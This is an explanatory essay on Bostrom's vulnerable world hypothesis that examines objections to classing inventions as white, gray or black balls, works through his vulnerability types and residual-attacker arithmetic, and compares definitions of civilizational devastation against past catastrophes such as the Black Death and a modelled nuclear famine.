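# Black Balls or Degrees of Harm: Objections to Sorting Inventions into Safe, Mixed and Civilization-Ending

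## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and what is the objection to its three colours?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that will very probably devastate civilization, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals and making states cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019. Earlier writers had worried that intelligent species might cause their own extinction through their inventions, but the physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

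Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls come in various shades and include both moderately harmful inventions and mixed blessings. A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, some gray ones and no black one. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck, not careful technology policy.

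The words "by default" in that definition extend it to inventions that a well-prepared civilization would survive but an unprepared one would not. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter popular version by Bostrom and van der Merwe, keeps only "invariably" and describes a gray ball as a mix of good and bad whose net effect is hard to estimate. The 2019 wording is more careful and is the fairer target for an objection. It also restricts black balls to a civilization's own inventions. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons did something similar to the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.

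### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons, which could have been a black ball. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making one had been easy, for example if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

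In this alternative history, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Physics will also keep advancing, and before long any inventive science student could work it out. So Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, as he did in real life, and the two write to President Roosevelt. Suppose, generously, that Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the unemployed physicists wonder what the danger is. Some figure it out, and some of those tell a friend to show off what they know, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Careless staff and foreign spies also leak the secret, and scientists in other countries make the discovery on their own.

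That leaves controlling the materials, but no civilization can give up metal. After nuclear explosions in a few cities, governments would probably find the political will to ban glass and seize batteries, but bits of glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. The survivors would abandon other cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant monitoring, with informers, police raids and possibly on-the-spot execution for owning banned materials.

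Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order breaks down, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and society disintegrates until it is too reduced for anyone to build a bomb. People would still remember the recipe, and the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

Glass, metal and a battery cannot in fact set off a nuclear explosion. Bostrom concludes that humanity drew a gray ball with nuclear weapons and was lucky. A calculation by Nielsen makes the luck easier to believe in. A kiloton of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, which costs something like $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nuclear weapons are expensive because of the only methods anyone has found for making them, not because of the energy they release, and nobody could have known beforehand how hard those methods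 would be.

### What the hypothesis states

Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom also states it precisely, without the urn metaphor. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the threshold for devastation well short of total destruction, at the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The "set of capabilities" could come from several inventions together rather than a single technology.

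The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Bostrom gives it three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough, or step in quickly enough, to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Well-run states try hard to prevent murder, and murders still happen.
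2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect global commons, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.
3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual human spread of motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

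The apocalyptic residual is what makes easy nukes so dangerous. One bomb ruins a city, not a civilization. But Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment would deter, which in a world of eight billion comes to more than eight thousand people. They would not need to meet or to plan anything together. A few hundred of them, each destroying one city for private reasons, would be enough. (Easy nukes illustrates only one of the four types of vulnerability that Bostrom distinguishes, and in the others people with ordinary motives, or plain bad luck, can do the damage.)

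Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the definition allows for a way to avoid devastation. He thinks two capacities would together stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities. The first is preventive policing, backed by ubiquitous surveillance, that could stop practically any individual or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their security interests conflict.

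### The objection to the colours

Bostrom concedes in his first footnote that the urn metaphor "has important limitations". The ones he discusses concern how the balls come out. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, giving inventors some warning, and elastic bands might tie some together, so that drawing one drags out others. The urn is probably long and narrow, since some technologies have to come before others, and a scuffling crowd reaches into it rather than one careful person. These refinements make the picture more realistic but leave the three colours unchanged.

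The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, doesn't question the three colours either. He thinks the urn may serve for philosophical thought experiments but finds it "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world. He objects to its randomness, because technologies build on one another and researchers could therefore map the space of possible ones in advance. He advises looking into the urn, finding the black balls and presumably leaving them there. This assumes that black balls are a distinct kind of thing that one could identify.

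The objection to the colours themselves is a reconstruction. No critic seems to have published it whole, and the people who come closest to its parts were mostly making some other point. It comes to three claims:

- Harm varies continuously, from the trivial to the total, so any line between a very dark gray ball and a black one is arbitrary.
- The death tolls of past disasters show no gap between moderate events and extreme ones, and there ought to be a gap if black balls were a separate kind of thing.
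- Societies can often repair partial damage, so the same blow may be an episode for one civilization and the end of another, and the colour is not a property of the ball alone.

These are independent. Harm could vary smoothly and still be beyond repair, for example, or disasters could come in two distinct sizes and recovery could still be common.

Bostrom partly accepts continuity by allowing shades of gray. Nielsen goes a little further. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own extinction near-inevitable, and he prefers to think of a continuum of positions between the two. But his continuum is between views about the whole urn of possible inventions, while the objection needs one between individual balls. Forum discussion of Bostrom's paper includes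 a blunter version of the objection, that every ball is gray.

Pointing out that harm comes in degrees is a weak objection on its own. Some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins. An arbitrary line does become a problem when much depends on which side of it a case falls. That may be true here, because inventions classed as black balls are supposed to count in favour of drastic changes to policing and world order.

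None of Bostrom's critics clearly makes the claim about gaps in the record. The economist Robin Hanson comes nearest in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), but his target is the popular idea that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He doubts it because he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from extreme, unlikely cases makes for bad policy. His post quotes the risk researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, the assault rifle and the nuclear weapon came out about level, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. This evidence concerns change over time and leaves open whether large disasters sit on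 the same smooth curve as small ones.

By Maxwell Tabarrok's figures in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the people then alive, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodians. He lists these cases to show that states have been the biggest killers, and he notes that none quite reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. An objector can read the same list as a continuous series of death tolls that comes close to that threshold. In statistical terms, the objector's claim is that death tolls follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but account for much of the total harm.

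This is hard to use against Bostrom, because he holds that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, so a record of past disasters could not contain the separate cluster that the objector fails to find there. Nielsen has a related reply to the argument that if some very easy route to ruin existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. He says that people rarely find dangerous weapons by chance. They find them when better understanding directs the search, so a long quiet period before that understanding arrives is little evidence of what comes after.

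The claim that harm depends on the society it strikes has the most support in print, up to a point. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He once thought their existence depended only on the laws of physics and the level of technology, but later decided this was too simple. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it.

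Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each coated in a thin layer of oxide. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. Then somebody makes a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium catches and burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which frees more oxygen and spreads the fire across the sands. The planet is his example of a vulnerable world whose inhabitants don't suspect the danger. It also shows that the same discovery, how to light a fire, can be a mostly white ball on Earth and a completely black one elsewhere.

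Tabarrok argues that a ball's colour can change over time and depends on which balls came out earlier. Cheap and effective vaccines would disarm bioterrorism, and if a defence against nuclear explosions had arrived before easy nukes, the easy-nukes ball would have changed colour and no vulnerability would have opened. He builds on Bostrom's remark that vulnerabilities open and close. Bostrom's phrase "by default" also allows for such changes, so he can accept much of this argument without conceding anything.

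But Nielsen's immune systems and Tabarrok's vaccines limit harm as it happens. The other half of the claim, that societies can rebuild afterward, is the part of the objection that relies most on inference. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is a hard case for it. A society can rebuild after a plague that has ended, but in Bostrom's scenario people remember how to make the bombs, so the bombs return whenever a recovery gets as far as glass and electricity.

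## How far does Bostrom's own account already grade the harm?

Bostrom introduces the three colours at the start of his paper and does little with them after that. He allows for various shades of gray but never ranks them or explains what makes one darker than another. Most of the grading in his account comes in a typology of four vulnerabilities, each of which depends on quantities that can vary, such as how many people a weapon kills, how hard it is to make, or how much somebody gains by using it.

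### The four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes."

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could expect retaliation after a surprise attack, partly because the other side kept missiles on submarines that seemed practically impossible to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider radius, and that missile launches had been very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have come out more or less unharmed, so even a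 side that didn't want a war could have attacked out of fear that the other was about to start one.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating even without a powerful actor. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. He also gives a general case in which an action saves anyone who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income, and civilization is devastated if half the world takes it. He guesses that an X of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would help only if X lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

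In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and by default its discovery leads to devastation that nobody intended. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake. He points to the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, where scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. The first nuclear test, nine years earlier, had depended on a correct calculation that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

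Bostrom remarks in a note that Type-0 could count as the limiting case of Type-1, because it needs zero ill-intentioned people. Several of his scenarios can therefore be ranked by how many malicious people it takes to devastate civilization. Easy nukes would take hundreds or thousands, a doomsday pathogen one person or one small group, and strangelets none.

### Ease of use and destructiveness

Bostrom makes the grading explicit for Type-1 vulnerabilities. A technology can be harder to use and still count as Type-1 if a single incident would be more destructive. He shows this with three variations on his "easy nukes" example.

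In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which definitely counts as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not quite count because most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group such as Al-Qaeda in 2001 would become a much greater threat. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people work for a year to produce a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point. This does count, because only one group has to succeed, and both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably last only a few years.

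The last two scenarios take the same amount of work but fall on different sides of the line because of what that work produces. In Bostrom's summary, a Type-1 vulnerability therefore exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm.

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent is 1.23 billion deaths. His figure of one person in a million for the residual gives 8,200 people. If each of them attacks once, they reach the threshold when the average attack kills 150,000. If only 1 per cent of people have the skills or equipment to use the weapon, and the residual is as common among them as among everyone else, there are 82 attackers, and each has to kill 15 million on average. That is more than the population of almost any city, so a bomb that destroys one city at a time would no longer be enough, though a disease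 might be.

In general, the number of attacks multiplied by the deaths per attack has to reach 1.23 billion. Moderately easy nukes falls well short. Even if all 8,200 members of the residual found each other and formed teams of five, each of the 1,640 teams would have to kill 750,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb killed something like 100,000, and it was several times more powerful than a device of a few kilotons. The teams could build another device the next year, and the year after. But would-be destroyers would have trouble finding each other, a problem that the lone attackers of easy nukes don't have.

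How sharp this line is depends on how many attackers the weapon requires. If people decide independently and 8,200 of them attack on average, the actual number will rarely be more than two hundred away from that average. A weapon that kills 160,000 people per use needs about 7,700 attacks to reach the threshold, so it almost certainly will, while one that kills 140,000 needs about 8,800 and almost certainly won't. Because a small change in the weapon moves the chance of devastation from nearly zero to nearly one, the exact probability meant by "extremely likely" hardly matters. Bostrom also appeals to the law of large numbers in his argument about easy nukes.

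The case is different when one attacker is enough. Suppose that anyone with the right training could release a pathogen that kills billions, and that one trained person in a million would do it. With 100,000 trained people, the chance that at least one of them would release it is about 10 per cent. With a million it is 63 per cent, and with three million it is 95 per cent. The probability rises smoothly, so it doesn't mark a point at which a gray ball becomes a black one.

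Both calculations are simplified. Nobody knows the size of the residual to within a factor of ten. People also copy each other, and Bostrom expects that a first attack would give many more people the idea. So even for easy nukes, it would be hard to tell in advance which side of the line a technology falls on.

Bostrom also expects more people to become able to use a black-ball technology over time. It might be hard to use at first and require special equipment, so that for several years only people with bioscience training in a certain kind of lab could use it. During that time, screening the people who work in those labs could noticeably reduce the risk. So an invention could start out fairly safe and become devastating once people found easier ways to do the same thing.

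### Halving the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the same graded picture to argue that improving people's motives would do little about Type-1 risk. He thinks that if persuasion or treatment halved the apocalyptic residual, the risk would fall by 5 or 10 per cent. He repeated the estimate in a 2019 conversation with Chris Anderson of TED, and a transcript is available on the subtitling site Amara.

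His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new black-ball technology would be, so we should spread our expectations fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. If a technology lets an average person easily kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior because each tenfold step gets the same probability.

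He doesn't print a calculation, but it's short. Let K be the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization with the new weapon, and let R be the number who actually exist. Devastation happens if K is no larger than R. Suppose K is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for m tenfold steps, with R somewhere inside this range. Then:

P(devastation) = log₁₀(R) / m

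Halving R takes log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, off the top of the fraction:

P(devastation after halving) = (log₁₀(R) − 0.30) / m

The number of steps, m, cancels out, so the fall in risk as a share of the original risk is 0.30 / log₁₀(R). For a residual of 8,200 people, log₁₀(R) is 3.91 and the risk falls by 7.7 per cent. A residual of about a thousand gives 10 per cent and one of about a million gives 5 per cent, so Bostrom's range covers any residual between roughly one person in 8 million and one in 8,000.

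Halving the number of attackers from 8,200 to 4,100 prevents civilization's devastation only if the weapon kills between 150,000 and 300,000 people per use. Deadlier weapons would still devastate civilization with 4,100 attackers, and weaker ones would not have done so with 8,200. On a logarithmic scale that band is narrow. Bostrom and van der Merwe give a simpler explanation, that in many cases a lone individual could devastate civilization, but this covers only the most destructive weapons.

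The result changes a good deal when fewer people have the means:

| Share of people with the means | Attackers | Deaths each must cause | Fall in risk from halving the residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8,200 | 150,000 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 820 | 1.5 million | 10% |
| 1% | 82 | 15 million | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 8 | 150 million | 33% |

The last row is rough because chance matters more with so few attackers. But the direction agrees with Bostrom's remark that trying to change people's motives is more promising when only a small group can use the technology.

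Bostrom's illustration doesn't quite produce his estimate. It starts at a million deaths per attacker, so with 8,200 attackers even the weakest weapon on that list is far over the threshold, and it is still far over with 4,100. Halving the residual would then not reduce the risk at all. To get a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent, one has to include weapons that kill a few hundred thousand people at a time, or assume a smaller residual. This doesn't weaken his conclusion, since a reduction of zero is even smaller than one of 7 per cent, but the estimate does depend on where the range of possible weapons begins.

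A more serious problem is that the estimate measures only whether deaths cross the threshold for devastation, and ignores how many people die beyond it. If a weapon kills 500,000 people per use, 8,200 attackers using it once each would kill 4.1 billion people, and 4,100 would kill 2.05 billion. Both outcomes are devastation by Bostrom's definition, so halving the residual counts as no reduction in risk, although it leaves two billion more people alive. Bostrom could fairly reply that nobody should be satisfied with a policy that leaves two billion dead, and that such a world would still need something much stronger. That is a reason to want more than a halved residual, but not to treat halving it as nearly worthless.

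### Why nuclear weapons count as gray

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads, which Bostrom says was more than enough to devastate civilization. Their use could therefore have crossed his threshold, yet he still calls nuclear weapons a gray ball.

The colour of a ball depends on how likely devastation is by default, as well as how bad the worst event could be. Two facts kept that probability down for nuclear weapons. The material for a bomb is hard to make, so only nine states have such weapons and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one, which rules out Type-1. And by the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure ability to strike back after an attack, so a first strike was not attractive enough for Type-2a. Bostrom also uses the label "gray-ball" for threats that can be handled by restricting access to materials and equipment, which fits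 how governments have dealt with plutonium and enriched uranium.

In the conversation on Amara, Bostrom said that nuclear weapons were "very close" to Type-2a. He reports conflicting views on how likely nuclear war was. In 2013, Lundgren used a dataset of near misses to put the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50 per cent. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability was very low throughout. The security of the submarines is also disputed. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the US knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, so strategic stability may have rested partly on a mistaken belief that they were secure.

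If Lundgren is right, nuclear war was more likely than not and humanity was lucky to avoid it. Civilization's survival is then weak evidence about the colour of the ball. But a bit more than an even chance still falls short of "extremely likely", so the ball remains gray under Bostrom's definition, though a very dark gray.

Bostrom's definition also gives no period within which devastation has to be extremely likely. Suppose the chance of nuclear war over the 45 years of the Cold War was 50 per cent, spread evenly, or about 1.5 per cent a year. If the same rate continued, the chance of at least one nuclear war would pass 95 per cent after about 195 years. This is not a forecast, since the rate surely hasn't been constant and not every nuclear war would kill 15 per cent of humanity. But the same technology can be gray over one lifetime and black over several.

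How long people remain exposed therefore matters. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the vulnerability opens when somebody finds the easy method. It closes when people can affordably prevent nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when technology has regressed so far that nobody can make the bombs. Regress might not be enough, because a stockpile of finished bombs could outlast the ability to build new ones. If no protective technology is possible and nothing regresses, the world is permanently vulnerable, and Bostrom allows that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. A small yearly risk from a gray technology is tolerable if the exposure will end, but the risk adds up if it won't.

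The nuclear ball could also become darker. Nielsen retells a conversation in which Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said that a crude bomb is alarmingly simple to build for someone who already has the fissile material. The main safeguard is the difficulty of getting that material, so Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy or in a smaller factory. He also cites research suggesting that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. That would push nuclear weapons toward Type-2a without any new kind of bomb.

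Bostrom also uses the name "golden balls" for inventions that, like Tabarrok's vaccines, make other balls less dangerous. In the Amara transcript he says that the urn may contain some, and that he doesn't know in which order they and the black balls will come out. The three original colours had no place for an invention valued mainly for its effect on another.

### What the grading leaves untouched

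Bostrom already treats harm as a matter of degree, so the simplest version of the objection, that he ignores this, is wrong. He lets the deaths per use vary from a few thousand to everyone. The ease of an attack, the strength of the incentives and the number of people involved vary too. A technology is "black" when enough of these quantities are high at once, so it doesn't have to be a special kind of invention.

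But Bostrom uses all of these graded quantities to define a yes-or-no outcome, in which civilization either suffers devastation or doesn't. If 8,200 attacks kill 140,000 people each, 14 per cent of humanity is dead, which is not enough to qualify on deaths alone, though it might qualify under the economic half of the definition. A catastrophe that kills 15 per cent and one that kills everyone both qualify, and the hypothesis as stated treats them the same, although Bostrom mentions that one could define a separate version for existential catastrophe. According to the transcript on Amara, he called the threshold "just a definitional matter" and pointed out that a different threshold would give a different probability.

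The probability also has a cutoff, but Bostrom gives no number for it. This can produce odd rankings. Suppose that one technology has a 40 per cent chance of killing everybody, and another has a 99 per cent chance of killing exactly 15 per cent of humanity. The first is a gray ball, because a 40 per cent chance is not "extremely likely", and the second is a black ball. The gray ball's expected death toll is about 3.3 billion, and the black ball's is about 1.2 billion. Anyone who could prevent only one of them would probably prevent the gray one.

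Bostrom could answer that he defined the hypothesis to ask whether the present world order can survive continued invention, and never meant the colours to rank technologies by how much people should fear them. A technology that almost certainly devastates civilization is the clearest case for a question about survival. This seems to be the right reading of the paper, but it also means that a gray label gives no reassurance, and that a policy built around finding black balls could miss some of the worst risks.

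Bostrom gives recovery the least attention. A vulnerability closes when the danger ends, whether or not the damage has been repaired. His definition of devastation sets a minimum duration only for economic losses, not for deaths, so a plague that kills 15 per cent of humanity counts the same whether the survivors rebuild within a generation or never do.

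## How much destruction counts as the devastation of civilization?

Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilization if it is "at least as bad" as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold far below extinction because he thinks many smaller disasters that happen under the semi-anarchic default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. Even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance, he argues, would presumably want a lot more of it if nothing less could prevent occasional region-wide destruction. People who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

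Nothing in the last century came close to either threshold. In a footnote, Bostrom adds up the shares of the world's population killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War, and 15 per cent is more than double the total. In absolute numbers, 15 per cent of today's population is 1.23 billion people, roughly eight times as many as died in all three disasters. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and the economy regained most of that within a few years, although some models suggest lasting damage to trade. Bostrom remarks that even the 9/11 attacks were insignificantly small by these standards.

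The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy because more events qualify, but it also weakens the case for Bostrom's focus on invention. He thinks technology plausibly threatens civilization more than nature does, but concedes that this is less clear for devastation than for extinction. Natural disasters that kill 15 per cent of humanity are presumably more common than ones that kill everybody.

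### Other definitions

Bostrom had earlier used a much lower bar. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unharmed. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, doesn't count. They leave the definition vague between these points, which are a factor of a thousand apart, and see no need yet for a precise cutoff. Their list of past global catastrophes runs from the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China to the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, leaves out the vague range and gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages.

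Several more recent definitions use a threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, but the figure doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population across a wide area and eventual recovery is possible. People can be affected without dying, so this is a much lower threshold than the death of 10 per cent.

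In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define "global decimation risk" as the probability that 10 per cent or more of the global population will die within years or decades, together with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food. Their definition of "global catastrophic risk" is the same except that the threshold is 25 per cent. They chose 10 per cent to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25 per cent to mark one that doesn't. Bostrom's 15 per cent falls between the two.

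The US Congress's Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization on a global scale. It gives no numerical threshold for that harm. It reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would cause human extinction.

Philosophers usually use "existential risk" to cover more than extinction. In Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), an existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth before its time, or ruin for good most of its chances of developing well. A civilization that collapsed and never recovered would qualify even if it still had a large population. It is hard to say exactly what counts as losing that potential, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the possible definitions. Some judge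 an event by how things actually turn out, others by the prospects it leaves at the time. On the second view, an event that made a good future very unlikely could be an existential catastrophe even if that future came about anyway.

Some researchers grade harm from AI on a scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, do this for "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They grade events by severity, which covers how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds. This gives three degrees:

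- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot. They use economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100 where 100 is $550 trillion. The line between Deviation and Bounded is $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. They took this figure from an American government threshold for a national-level event and adjusted it for inflation. The upper line is existential catastrophe.

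This scale has less to say about the middle of the range than its two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario gets the same score for persistence as for severity. Persistence also ends when somebody stops the damage, not when anybody repairs it. And the 12 scenarios start at $30 billion, so none of them is a Deviation. A $30 billion disruption and a plague that killed a billion people would both count as Bounded. (AI developers' own lines can also be low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and criticises it as vague.)

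### Four catastrophes under each definition

The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people by the usual estimate, or about 3 per cent of a world population of about 1.8 billion. The Second World War killed about 75 million out of 2.3 billion, also about 3 per cent.

The Black Death is harder to classify because nobody knows how many people it killed. Europe lost between a quarter and a half of its population, perhaps 20 to 40 million people. The world then had about 450 million people, so the European deaths alone were 4 to 9 per cent of humanity. Estimates that include Asia and the Middle East run from 75 to 200 million, or 17 to 44 per cent.

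The fourth case, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, is hypothetical. Such a war would burn cities, and soot from the fires could reach the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would be left. The six wars they modeled would produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Five are India–Pakistan wars of different sizes and the sixth is between the United States and Russia, according to an article on the study, *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions*.

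Xia and colleagues found that more than 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost all countries. Livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops, and wasting less food would help only a little. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the second figure a little more cautiously, as 5 billion people "on the brink of death".

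These estimates are uncertain at almost every step. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists uncertainties about the number of cities hit, the smoke they would produce, the share of the soot that would rise high enough, and how well trade and industry would hold up. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Reisner and colleagues predict less soot from a nuclear exchange than some other modellers do, with less spread and milder effects.

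The table takes the 2 billion figure at face value.

| Definition | 1918 influenza | Second World War | Black Death | Famine after an India–Pakistan war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global catastrophe, 10 million deaths (Bostrom and Ćirković) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic, 10% affected (*The AI Risk Spectrum*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Significant setback to civilization worldwide (US Act) | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
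| Decimation, 10% dead and critical systems disrupted (Kemp and colleagues) | No | No | Depends on the estimate | Yes |
| Devastation, 15% dead or output halved for a decade (Bostrom) | No | No | Depends on the estimate | Yes |
| Global catastrophe, 25% dead and critical systems disrupted (Kemp and colleagues) | No | No | Only on high estimates | Borderline |
| Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) | No | No | No | Probably not |

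The influenza and the war count as global catastrophes by the 2008 standard, but they would have had to kill about five times as many people to count as devastation by the 2019 one.

The Black Death's classification changes the most depending on which estimate of deaths is used. European deaths alone don't reach 10 per cent of the world's population. The low estimate for the whole affected area passes Bostrom's threshold, and the high estimate passes every threshold except the existential one. Even then, the condition about critical global systems is hard to apply, because the fourteenth century had no global food system to disrupt and the plague did not reach the Americas.

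Whether the famine reaches the 25 per cent line depends on which population figure is used. Two billion deaths are 25 per cent of the 8.0 billion people alive when the study came out in 2022, but 24.4 per cent of the 8.2 billion alive now. If the models that predict less soot are right, most of the deaths would probably happen in the two countries at war, and the war might count as a catastrophe only by the lower standards. The existential entry is "probably not" because *Extinction of the human species* judges a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, though whether the survivors could rebuild is a separate question.

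### What each measure misses

A fixed number of deaths is a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. Ten million people were about 2 per cent of humanity when the Black Death arrived and are 0.12 per cent today. Whether deaths reach a fixed threshold also depends on what counts as one disaster. Smoking kills at least 7 million people a year, so it passes the 2008 threshold of 10 million about every year and a half, but few people would call it a single event. Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge that their list of catastrophes depends on how one divides up misfortunes and chronic conditions.

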